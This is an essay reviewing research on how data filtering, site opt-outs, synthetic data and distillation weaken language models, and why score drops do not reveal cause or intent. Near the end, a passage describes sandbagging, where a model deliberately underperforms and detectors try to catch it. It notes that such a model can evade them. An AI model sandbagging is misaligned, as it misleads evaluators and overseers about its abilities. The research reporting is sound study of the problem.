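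An earlier study of models that learn from images and their captions, *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024), compared training on raw web data with training on a filtered tenth of it. The filtered data produced better models when training was short. By the time the model had seen each filtered example about 32 times, the raw data gave better results, because the model learned less from the filtered examples with each repetition.

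Other recent results in favour of filtering fit this account. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compares models trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens, chosen either by a filter or at random. The filtered text gave significantly better results on eight common tests, but both models got the same amount of text, so filtering did not reduce the quantity. Nait Saada and colleagues also avoided repetition, and they found no clear link between the best cut-off and the amount of compute. A quality filter can therefore help a model trained on each page once and hold back a larger one trained on the same pages many times.

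### Toxicity filters and the ability to recognise abuse

A toxicity filter removes insults, threats, profanity and sexually explicit text. Longpre and colleagues scored documents with Perspective, a classifier trained on human ratings of online comments, and removed those above various thresholds. Models trained on the remaining text were less likely to produce toxic text, as intended, but they were also worse at recognising it, even after further training on labelled examples of hate speech and offensive language. Such models would be less useful for moderating a forum.

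Removing the least toxic pages, the reverse of the usual filter, gave the best results at recognising toxic text on every test set. This is to be expected if a model's ability to recognise toxic text depends on seeing it in training.

The losses on ordinary questions are harder to explain. Longpre and colleagues point out that a model trained on filtered data has less text to learn from, but the kind of text removed must matter as well. Their strict quality filter removed more than half of C4 and the overall score still went up slightly, while their strict toxicity filter removed 39% and the score fell by 2.7%.

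A likely reason is that "toxic" documents are often good ones. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were about two and a half times as long as average, and highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than harmless ones. Books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source in the Pile but also scored high on quality, and a classifier that reacts to strong language can't distinguish a novel from abusive text. When Longpre and colleagues left books out of the training data, the model produced less toxic text, but it was also worse at recognising toxicity and answering general questions.

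Removing toxic text may also make the remaining toxicity harder to control. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on varying proportions of clean and toxic data. More toxic data made the raw models more toxic, but it also made their internal representation of toxicity more distinct from other features. When the researchers suppressed toxicity by adjusting the models' internal activity during text generation, the models trained on more toxic data achieved a better balance between harmless output and general ability.

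Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model, which refused too many harmless requests, was likewise harder to steer selectively. Their token-level filtering had the opposite effect, so filtering doesn't always make a model harder to steer. Both studies also used small models.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) kept toxic text in the training data and labelled how toxic it was, instead of removing it. A model trained this way can learn what abuse looks like and still avoid producing it. Their best version reduced the probability of toxic output by up to 61%, kept its accuracy on five standard tasks, and improved slightly at detecting bias, so at least some of the damage from toxicity filtering is avoidable.

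### Whose text goes missing

C4's original creators used a keyword list instead, which was first compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting "bad" words such as "sex". In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the pages the list removed with those it kept, checking for mentions of minority identities and for dialects of English associated with non-white speakers. They found that the list disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, but they did not train models to see how this affected them.

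*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) measured how often filters remove mentions of people. It matched names in five samples of English pages from Common Crawl to a database of 10.8 million people, then ran seven filters over the text. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people with origins in formerly colonised countries, it removed 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. A second word list and three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, though usually more for women than for men.

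Some of this removal was intended. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered samples.

The filter also had little effect on the overall gender balance. Based on Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures, women accounted for about 21.5% of mentions before the C4 word list was applied and 21.2% after, so nearly all of the imbalance existed before filtering. A few percent fewer mentions would probably make no difference to what a model knows about a famous person, but could stop it from learning a fact that it would otherwise have barely learned. Nobody can say how many such facts there are without training models to find out.

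Quality filters had much larger effects, in the opposite direction. One that used Wikipedia as its reference removed 15.1% of mentions of Western men and 12.7% of mentions of Western women. Another, based on web pages that Reddit users had recommended, removed 44.6% and 33.1% respectively, which raised women's share of all mentions to about 25%.

These quality filters did a poor job of removing harmful text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. For the Reddit-based filter, the figures were 55% and 69%. Both filters were more likely to keep harmful sentences than other sentences, which may help explain why Longpre and colleagues' quality-filtered models produced more toxic text.

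Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers say less about these filters in recent reports than in earlier ones. Outsiders usually can't repeat such a count on a commercial model's training corpus.

### Two image generators

Developers of image generators ran into the same problem in 2022, and OpenAI traced its effect from the dataset to the model. *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations*, a post by the company, describes how it removed violent and sexual images from DALL·E 2's training data, then compared a model trained on the filtered images with one trained on the unfiltered set. When prompted for a picture of a chief executive, the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew men almost exclusively.

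Filtering made the word "woman" about 14% less frequent in the captions, but "man" only about 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggested that the original data contained more sexualised images of women, and that its classifiers might also be biased. A filter against sexual images would then remove a larger share of the images of women than of men, and the model would become less likely to depict an executive as a woman.

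OpenAI corrected this without putting the removed images back. It trained another classifier to tell filtered from unfiltered data, then used its output to give extra weight to the kinds of image that the filter had made rarer. With the new weights, the frequencies of both words came within about 1% of their original levels, and the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. Reweighting can make the remaining pictures of women count for more, but it can't restore a kind of picture that the filter has removed completely.

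The case of Stable Diffusion 2.0 is less clear. Stability AI released this open image generator in November 2022, after using a strict automatic filter to remove adult images from its training data. Users soon complained that it drew human bodies badly, and many blamed the filter. About two weeks later, the company released version 2.1, made by training 2.0 further on less strictly filtered data. The company said the original filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the dataset and had caught too many harmless images.

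The developer confirmed the change in the data, and the explanation for the bad anatomy is plausible. But the versions that users compared differed in more than the filter. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the component that interprets the written request, which could by itself have changed the results for many prompts. Version 2.1 had extra training as well as a looser filter. Neither comparison isolates the filter's effect as OpenAI's matched models did.

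### Sites that refuse crawlers

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated collectors which pages to leave alone. Since mid-2023, many publishers have used it to turn away AI companies. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured what a developer loses by respecting these refusals, including those added after a page had entered the public archives. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, and removed every site that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025. The collection lost 8% of its tokens, notably from news, science and medical sites.

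They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one with all the data and one without the opted-out sites. Across ten general tests, the first averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%, a negligible difference. The second model's lead comes entirely from one test, Winogrande, where it scored 5.3 points higher. Without that test, it would be about 0.3 points behind, which is also negligible.

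Fan and colleagues went further and removed 1,158 news publishers from the training data, whether or not they had opted out. The average score was 42.6%, and scores on recent events and political facts did not drop either. The model had evidently learned much of the news from other sources. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* article. After opted-out sites were removed, 0.267% still did, and many of the matches the researchers checked were republished articles. An opt-out filter therefore doesn't reliably keep copyrighted material out of a model, because other sites may have copied it.

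Specialist knowledge has fewer copies, and there was some sign that a model lost some of it. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens that excluded the opted-out sites, then trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the major medical sites that had opted out. Adding the medical sites raised the score on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on a set of public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding news or mathematics sites instead changed the PubMedQA score by only 0.2 points, so the medical gain there looks real, though small. On the public health and science claims, mathematics and science sites alone added 1.1 points, so perhaps half of that gain is unrelated to medicine. The same experiment on a model with far less training showed no consistent benefit.

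The model trained from scratch without the opted-out sites also did noticeably worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to fool language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that much of the tabular data comes from scientific sites and that newspapers help models resist false claims. They tested neither explanation, and the second fits poorly with their finding that newspapers hardly mattered elsewhere.

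They also report a loss of knowledge specific to the *New York Times*. On 1,000 questions about its articles, the model trained on all the data scored 28.9% and the one trained without the opted-out sites scored 27.5%. Chance could easily produce this difference of 14 questions. A third model, which received the opted-out text only in its last 10 billion tokens of training, scored 26.9%, lower than the model that never received it. Given how models learn, excluding a single publisher quite likely reduces a model's knowledge of rare facts from its articles, but this test is too small to establish that.

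The results describe the web in January 2025, when mostly large publishers had refused and many smaller sites still carried similar material. If those sites refuse too, the copies that protected general knowledge will disappear. Medical knowledge would probably suffer first, since more of it comes from a few publishers. Fan and colleagues could not test models larger than 1.5 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether the gap would widen or shrink at commercial scale.

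## What does a shift to synthetic data cost?

Filters leave a developer with less text, and more websites now refuse crawlers. Developers can make up the difference by having a model write training text, called synthetic data. This can also weaken a model trained on it, even when every sentence is correct.

### Rewriting pages and writing new ones

Developers produce synthetic text in two main ways. In rephrasing, a model rewrites a web page, perhaps as an encyclopedia entry or as questions and answers. WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training) and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC are well-known examples. In generation from scratch, a model receives only a topic or a few keywords and writes from what it learned in training, as with the synthetic textbooks used to train Microsoft's early Phi models.

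When a model rephrases an existing page, the result can contain facts the model never learned, but a textbook it generates from scratch contains only what it learned or made up. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) calls rephrasing the dominant method and lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using it heavily or benefiting from it.

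### Dilution

Suppose a developer has enough compute to train a model on one trillion tokens, and 0.01% of its web text is about beekeeping. A corpus taken entirely from the web would contain 100 million tokens about beekeeping. Replacing half of that corpus with synthetic text about mathematics and code would cut this to 50 million, even though nobody filtered out beekeeping and even if the synthetic text is excellent.

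As with a filter, the rarest facts are most at risk. The model would have to be about 1.8 times larger to make up for the halved frequency, based on Gu and colleagues' exponent. If the developer instead added the synthetic text to the full trillion web tokens, the model would train on every beekeeping page, but the subject's share of the corpus would still halve.

*AFCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, replaced 5 billion of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training mix with synthetic text about facts from Wikipedia. The average score over twelve general tests rose by 1.1 points, but five of the twelve scores fell, by between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Some of those falls may be noise.

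### Rare facts

Generated text can also leave out rare facts by chance. Suppose a fact appears in 1 of 100,000 documents, and a model trained on them reproduces every fact exactly as often as it saw it. The developer has this model generate 100,000 new documents. The probability that none of them contains the fact is

(1 − 1/100,000)<sup>100,000</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−1</sup> ≈ 0.37.

So there is a 37% chance that the generated set omits the fact, in which case a second model trained only on that set cannot pass it on to a third. A fact that appeared in five of the original documents would be missing less than 1% of the time. Real generators probably lose rare facts more often than this, since a model often fails to learn something that appears only once in its training data.

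Rewriting every page doesn't avoid the problem, because the rewrites lose facts. Wang and colleagues extracted facts from Wikipedia articles, had a model rewrite the articles with the WRAP and Nemotron-CC recipes, and used another model to check which facts were still there. They found 73% of the facts in the WRAP text and 77% in the Nemotron-CC text, or 61% and 67% for articles with 100 or more facts. The check was strict, so a full date shortened to a year counted as a loss. The rewrites tended to drop people and places mentioned only in passing, as well as single rows of tables and lists.

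To test whether these omissions affect a model, the researchers built their own recipe, AFCS (Atomic-Fact-Conditioned Synthesis), which extracts the facts first and then generates text around each one. This raised coverage to 85%. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on a further 20 billion tokens from each recipe and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about named entities. The table sorts the questions by how many people view the entity's page each month.

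| Monthly page views | 7B: before | 7B: WRAP | 7B: AFCS | 32B: before | 32B: WRAP | 32B: AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 25.1 | 32.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 32.6 | 40.3 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 11.6 | 14.7 | 20.6 | 16.0 | 19.0 | 26.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 26.1 | 29.0 | 33.1 | 36.8 |
| Over 10,000 | 50.6 | 48.7 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 59.1 | 58.1 |

The two recipes gave similar results for popular entities, but AFCS led on obscure ones by about six points at 7 billion parameters and nearly eight at 32 billion, so the larger model did not make up for the facts that WRAP had dropped. Training on the WRAP text still improved recall of obscure entities compared with no extra training, but that comparison doesn't show whether the original articles would have taught more. Page views are only a rough guide to difficulty, because the least-viewed entities did not get the lowest scores.

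AFCS differs from WRAP in more than coverage. In a cleaner test of coverage, Wang and colleagues trained on questions and answers about either all of the extracted facts or half of them. The half set had more questions about each fact, which kept the token budget the same. The 7-billion-parameter model's PopQA score rose 4.0 points from its starting level when trained on all the facts, but only 1.8 points, about half as much, when trained on half.

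### Gaps and refusals in the teacher

Distillation is training a new model (the student) on the outputs of an older one (the teacher). A student can learn little from its teacher about a subject if the teacher has no knowledge of it, and the same seems true if the teacher has that knowledge but its outputs no longer show it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using models of 100 million parameters trained on equal amounts of English and Korean. They applied three unlearning methods, which alter a trained model so that it stops showing an ability, in this case Korean. They then trained a new model (the student), starting from random weights, to copy the predictions of the unlearned model (the teacher). They trained both on Korean text for up to 500 steps, at several learning rates, and recorded the fastest recovery of Korean.

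The teacher recovered its Korean quickly, so the unlearning had only hidden it. The student took much longer, and in some cases was nearly as slow as a model that had never seen Korean. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with arithmetic when they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

In a control experiment, researchers trained the original bilingual model to imitate an English-only model until their outputs were nearly identical. The bilingual model still relearned Korean far faster than the English-only model learned it. A model that started from random weights and trained on the same outputs did not have this advantage. Two models can therefore behave alike even when only one has a hidden capability.

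A capability that is hidden in the teacher can thus be missing from the student. If one developer deliberately suppresses a subject in a model and another distils from that model, the second developer can unintentionally produce a model that lacks the subject too, and may know nothing about it. The evidence comes from very small models, though, and the students copied the teacher's full set of probabilities for each token, whereas most synthetic corpora contain only text. Text carries less information about the teacher, so it would probably pass on no more of a hidden ability than the probabilities did.

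Lee and colleagues also tried a larger model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, with questions on weapons-related biology and cybersecurity. The student was a copy of the unlearned model with its weights shrunk by a quarter, rather than a fresh model. This slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, which the researchers attribute to too little repair training.

A student can also learn refusals from its teacher. If the teacher refuses to write about a subject, its output gives the student examples of refusing. If the developer discards those examples, the student gets no text on the subject. Even if the teacher never refuses, whoever designs the corpus decides how often the student declines to answer. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias, describes a corpus called SYNTH, which models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. In a fifth of SYNTH's factual question-and-answer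 examples, the right response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

One model trained only on SYNTH, with 13 billion parameters of which about 1 billion are active at a time, declined to describe 20% of a sample of subjects from SYNTH's source articles. *It's All Training* reports that it declined 67% of subjects from other Wikipedia articles. When the model did answer, 82% of its checkable claims were right for subjects from the source articles, compared with 62% for the others, so most of its refusals on unfamiliar subjects probably reflect real ignorance. OLMoE, which has as many active parameters but was trained on web text, declined 7% of the subjects from other articles and was right 81% of the time. But OLMoE had trained on about 100 times as much text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic data.

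### Narrower wording and format

A single model tends to produce a narrow range of phrasings and formats. The Pleias researchers found this even when they prompted one large model with rotating instructions. They instead trained a 12-billion-parameter model to write the questions, and randomly chose each question's type, difficulty, imagined user and language.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, found that synthetic text covered a slightly smaller range of words than natural text. Models had higher loss on tokens that were common in the test texts but rare or absent in their training data, such as the Danish word *hvor*. However, unfiltered web text did not give the best results, even though it had the widest vocabulary and most closely matched the test texts.

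The same narrowing can raise test scores if the new format resembles the test. DatologyAI estimates that only 2.7% of web text is conversational and found that adding conversational text improved results, though the benefit levelled off quickly. In the Pleias experiments, two 600-million-parameter models trained on encyclopedia pages and educational documents gave no valid multiple-choice answers until they had some post-training. A matched model trained on SYNTH could answer before post-training and still led by 16 to 17 points after it. Some of that lead may reflect greater familiarity with the format, since 100 million tokens of post-training is little practice compared with a whole corpus of questions and answers.

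### How much synthetic text helps

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of natural and synthetic text mixed in different proportions. The natural text came unfiltered from Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text, either by rewriting web pages or by writing textbook chapters from scratch.

Models trained only on rewritten web pages learned no faster than models trained only on natural text. Models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds natural text reached the same loss as those trained on natural text alone with 5 to 10 times less training at the larger data budgets. In a finer search by Kang and colleagues, the best share of rewritten text settled near 30%. The best share of synthetic textbooks was often below 5% in the smaller runs and rose with scale. Training on synthetic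 textbooks alone gave clearly higher loss than training on natural web pages alone.

Larger generators improved the data only up to a point. Kang and colleagues rewrote the same pages with Llama 3 models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each version. The 8-billion-parameter generator produced better training data than the 3-billion one. The 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion one, and was consistently worse for pages rewritten in an encyclopedic style. DatologyAI also reports only marginal gains from generators above 3 billion parameters.

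The 30% figure depends on what text the rewriting replaces. Rewriting an unfiltered page also cleans it up, so a developer who starts from well-filtered pages might gain less. The figure is also for average loss, not recall of rare facts. A high share of synthetic text worked less well for larger models, although the study tested none above 3 billion parameters.

DatologyAI reports favourable results for synthetic data. Its synthetic dataset, BeyondWeb, made up 40% of the training text in a comparison at three model sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 180 billion tokens, averaged 63.7% on 14 tests, against 56.6% for a model trained only on lightly filtered web text. It reached the web-trained model's final score after 23 billion tokens. The models trained with BeyondWeb scored higher with 40% less ordinary web text, so the dilution did no visible harm to the abilities the tests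 measure.

DatologyAI sells data curation, and BeyondWeb is part of its product, so it has an interest in this result. BeyondWeb also had an advantage in the comparison, because its rewrites started from selected high-quality pages. When the company applied a WRAP recipe to the lightly filtered pages, the gain was only 1.8 points at both 1 and 3 billion parameters. The 14 tests cover school science, reading, common sense and general exam knowledge, mostly in multiple-choice form. None of them measures unaided recall of obscure facts, where Wang and colleagues found the largest differences.

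Synthetic text is least likely to dilute the training data when real text has run out. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a 300-million-parameter model trained with only 200 million real tokens. Adding rewrites of those documents lowered its loss on real text from 3.55 to 3.41, and the benefit levelled off at about 32 rewrites per document. The alternative was to repeat the same documents, so the rewrites did not displace any new real text.

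### The dispute over model collapse

The losses described so far can occur after only one round of training on synthetic data. Model collapse is the feared build-up of such losses as each generation of models learns from the last. Shumailov and colleagues, whose best-known paper on it appeared in 2024, described an early stage in which models lose rare content and a late stage in which their output barely resembles the original data. In one experiment, they trained OPT-125M, a small Meta language model, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output.

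In the worked example, if each generation trains only on 100,000 documents from the one before, the fact can't come back once it has vanished. The chance that it has vanished is 37% after one round, 53% after two and about 84% after ten.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers don't throw away their real data. If synthetic text accumulates beside the original documents, the average error stays bounded, even as the real share of the corpus shrinks towards zero. In the example, the fact can no longer disappear, because its original document is still there, but it can become rarer. If the first generated set misses it, it then appears in 1 of 200,000 documents. A large model can withstand this dilution better than a small one.

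Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some define collapse as a rise in average error, which may be slight, catastrophic or endless. Others define it as a loss of variety, a loss of rare content or the appearance of invented content. Two groups even disagreed about the same chart, which showed an image generator's error doubling over five rounds and then levelling off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other said it wasn't because the error had stopped rising.

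The OPT-125M experiment has the same ambiguity. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the model's error rose at first, then fell and settled between 12.5% and 50% above its starting level. The model got meaningfully worse but was far from useless.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the alarming results mostly come from experiments that delete all earlier data after every round, which no major developer does. They expect training sets to keep growing, filters to improve, and synthetic text to be added to real text. Under those conditions, they predict no catastrophic rise in average error. They still expect models to lose some rare content, but say nobody knows how much or how fast.

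They also estimate that total collapse, in which only one kind of output remains, would take trillions of generations at the scale of the public web. But in the same simple model of repeated sampling, a particular rare fact can disappear in the first round.

Later theory supports both sides. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that a developer trains only one sequence of models, so an average over many imagined sequences is a poor guide. It gives a setting in which the variety of a single sequence vanishes with probability one. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that in networks of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing, as long as its sources are stable. That model can still lack any fact missing from its sources' text.

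The Allen Institute currently uses natural text in pretraining and a large share of synthetic data only in mid-training, which resembles the case in which real data are kept. Training a small model entirely on another model's output is closer to the case in which real data are replaced, because the developer replaces the whole corpus in one step. Anything the teacher model's text leaves out is then missing from the training data immediately.

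### Phi, and the separate effects of size and data

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known example of strong reasoning combined with weak factual recall. Phi-1.5, released in 2023, had 1.3 billion parameters and learned mostly from synthetic textbooks, yet it matched the scores of much larger models. Microsoft brought back selected web text for later versions. According to Kang and colleagues' summary of the 2024 Phi-4 report, Microsoft argued that synthetic text particularly helps reasoning when the training budget is large and more web text adds little. It also acknowledged limited factual grounding and a risk of made-up answers.

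The Phi models were small, which limits how many facts they could store. *It's All Training* cites two estimates of this limit, roughly 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. For Phi-1.5, that is 325 to 585 megabytes, whatever text it was trained on. Synthetic data therefore can't be the only cause of its weak recall.

Comparisons between finished models don't settle the question. When the Pleias researchers asked models to describe Wikipedia subjects, the articles supported an average of 29.5% of the claims by Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 31.6% of those by Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which has less than a sixth as many. Among claims that the articles either supported or contradicted, however, Phi-4-mini was right more often, 77% of the time against 66%. It also made more claims that the articles neither supported nor contradicted, so its lower overall figure isn't clear evidence that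 it knows less than the smaller model.

Experiments that hold size fixed are more informative. In one, the Pleias researchers removed the worked reasoning from SYNTH and retrained the same 600-million-parameter model. Its score fell by 9 points on a test of truthfulness and by 10 points on a test of nuclear engineering knowledge and reasoning, while factual recall changed by half a point. Reasoning text can evidently improve some scores much more than it improves recall.

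The same pattern appears in Wang and colleagues' results for a 7-billion-parameter model. Olmo 3's standard mid-training mix, which is more than half synthetic, raised the average over the twelve general tests from 57.8% to 68.2%. Factual recall, measured by PopQA, did not fall, but it rose only from 23.1% to 23.2%.

Before any extra training, Wang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 29.2% on PopQA, about six points above their smaller model. Training the smaller model on 20 billion well-chosen tokens of AFCS text raised its score to 29.8%, so on this test the training helped about as much as a more than fourfold increase in size. All of this text came from English Wikipedia, which suits questions about named entities, and they did not test scientific papers, law or code.

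## Why can't a lower score show its own cause?

In most of these experiments, researchers trained their own models and knew exactly what they had changed. An outsider who tests two versions of a commercial model usually knows only that the newer one scores lower. The model may not have become weaker, as a dispute in 2023 illustrates.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

By the middle of 2023, many ChatGPT users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse since its release in March. According to one rumour, OpenAI had weakened it to save computing costs, but the company denied this. That July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, and seemed to confirm the users' belief. The table includes some further tests from the paper.

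| Test (% correct) | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 97.6 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 86.8 |
| Programming problems, answer run as written | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| Programming problems, non-code text removed | 52 | 70 | 46 | 48 |
| Counting "happy" numbers, asked to reason in steps | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Counting "happy" numbers, not asked to | 27.0 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 27.6 |

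The result on primes got the most attention, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called it "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy". *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

They wrote a matching test of 500 composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. Each was the product of two primes and had no small factors, so a model couldn't rely on shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these numbers prime too, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 switched in the other direction.

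On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, both versions of GPT-4 would therefore have scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The 97.6% and 2.4% are how often each version answered "prime". Even when the March version wrote out its reasoning, it typically listed the possible divisors and then gave an answer without dividing by any of them. This evidence suggests that GPT-4's default answer changed, and that it had little ability to identify primes before the change.

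The programming score fell because the June version put formatting marks around its code, so the code no longer ran as written. With the marks removed, the June version scored higher than the March version.

The result for happy numbers is harder to dismiss. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. When asked to reason in steps, the March version counted them correctly on most questions. The correct count varied, so a default answer that happened to be right can't easily explain this. The June version usually answered that there was only one. Its score without the request for steps had not fallen, so it had lost the benefit of reasoning.

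Chen, Zaharia and Zou mostly blamed a decline in instruction following, but their test of it was also strict. Compliance with one kind of instruction fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, apparently because the June version put its answer in brackets as asked but capitalized the first letter.

In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor summed up the episode by saying that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, so bringing out the same capability took slightly different prompts. This explanation fits the programming result well, but for happy numbers it is only plausible until someone finds a prompt that restores the March score. Neither side claimed to have evidence that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 on purpose, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors weren't suggesting it.

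### Missing or hidden, deliberate or incidental

When an ability has really weakened, whether it is still in the weights is a separate question from whether the developer meant to weaken it. Any combination of answers is possible.

| | Missing | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | A filter removes virology papers before pretraining | Unlearning suppresses a subject in a finished model |
| **Incidental** | A toxicity filter leaves a model worse at recognising abuse | An update leads a model to put formatting marks around its code |

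O'Brien and colleagues' biothreat filter is the clearest case of deliberate removal. Unlearning has the same purpose but usually leaves the knowledge in place. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) attacked several unlearned models to bring back facts learned in pretraining. They recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method that had preserved the model's other abilities.

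The incidental loss from Longpre and colleagues' toxicity filters seems to have been real, because the models were still worse at recognising abuse after further training on labelled examples. GPT-4's formatting marks only hid an ability, and as far as anyone knows, nobody intended them to.

Even when a researcher knows exactly what a model was trained on, it can be hard to tell whether a capability is missing or hidden. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models only on games in which no player was ever in check, then showed them positions in which a player was in check. The legal reply the models ranked highest matched the move actually played in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models with normal training.

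The models had learned much, but not all, of the skill from the rest of the game. Another model's training games included checks, but it was never trained to predict the replies. It put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normal model. Depending on the measure, an observer could call the skill nearly intact or badly damaged.

### Causes that leave the capability alone

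A score can also fall when the ability hasn't changed. For example, a separate filter around the model may block questions, and a tester who counts blocked questions as wrong will record a fall in knowledge.

The developer may also have changed how it runs the model. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced weeks of complaints in spring 2026 about its programming assistant to three changes:

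- On March 4, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, so the model thought for less time before answering.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The model became forgetful and repeated itself.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. One evaluation later linked this to a 3% drop.

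The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says it couldn't reproduce the problems at first and had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The company's API, through which programmers use the models directly, was unaffected, so a tester using it would have missed the real problems that users of the assistant were having.

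Changes to the test can also lower a score. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored nearly seven points lower when the answer options were hidden. An observer who showed the options to one version of a model and hid them from the next would have recorded that drop even if the model hadn't changed. Similarly, if test questions and answers leaked into an older model's training data but not a newer one's, the newer model will score lower even if both know the subject equally well.

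Finally, a model may answer badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Dingeto (2026) argues in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* that a model hiding an answer and a model that never knew it can give the same wrong output, so a tester has to look at the model's internal activity. That is true of a single answer, but the paper's results suggest that a tester can learn more from patterns across many answers.

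Dingeto scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that used only the models' behaviour scored 0.645 on a model he had trained to sandbag, and 0.845 and 0.860 on two models that other researchers had modified to conceal knowledge. A detector that read internal activity scored 0.718, 0.892 and 0.848 on the same three models. Dingeto warns that a model trained to evade his method can defeat it.

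### Why behaviour says little about intent

Suppose one developer filters a corpus for quality, another filters it for safety, and both drop the same documents. If they train in the same way, they will get the same model, apart from random variation between runs. Testing the models can't reveal which developer filtered for safety, because the reason for dropping a document doesn't affect training.

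This can be written as a formula. Let *B* be the model's behaviour, *D* the data and training procedure, and *I* the developer's intent. Then

*P*(*B* | *I*) = Σ<sub>*D*</sub> *P*(*B* | *D*) × *P*(*D* | *I*).

Intent appears only in the last term, so behaviour is evidence of intent only to the extent that developers with different aims choose different data and training.

Accidental and deliberate removals of training data often have different effects, but the overlap can be large. Longpre and colleagues found that biomedical papers got low quality scores in one large corpus, so a quality filter applied there could remove many of the papers that a biosafety filter targets. The quality filter would probably also remove papers in other fields, and an outsider could look for that wider damage. But some accidental losses are narrow, such as the loss of medical knowledge when a few publishers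 refuse AI crawlers.

Damage to neighbouring subjects doesn't prove that the removal was accidental either, because a deliberate removal can cause it even when done perfectly. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) defines unlearning by comparison with a model retrained without the unwanted data. If those data also helped the model with a useful skill, a properly unlearned model must get worse at that skill too, down to the retrained model's level.

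Developers can also foresee a loss and accept it. Before Anthropic lowered the default effort in its programming assistant, its tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" on most tasks but much shorter waits. The company chose speed, told users why, and reversed the decision a month later. In its post about these events, it also says that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be consistent with the decision, since the model hadn't changed and the company's aim was speed. A useful test of whether a loss was intended is whether the developer would have been disappointed if the ability had survived. Anthropic would presumably have been pleased, so this loss counts as incidental, even though the company expected it.

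O'Brien and colleagues made a similar choice when they preferred to filter too much rather than too little. They meant to remove biothreat knowledge and accepted the loss of some harmless text.

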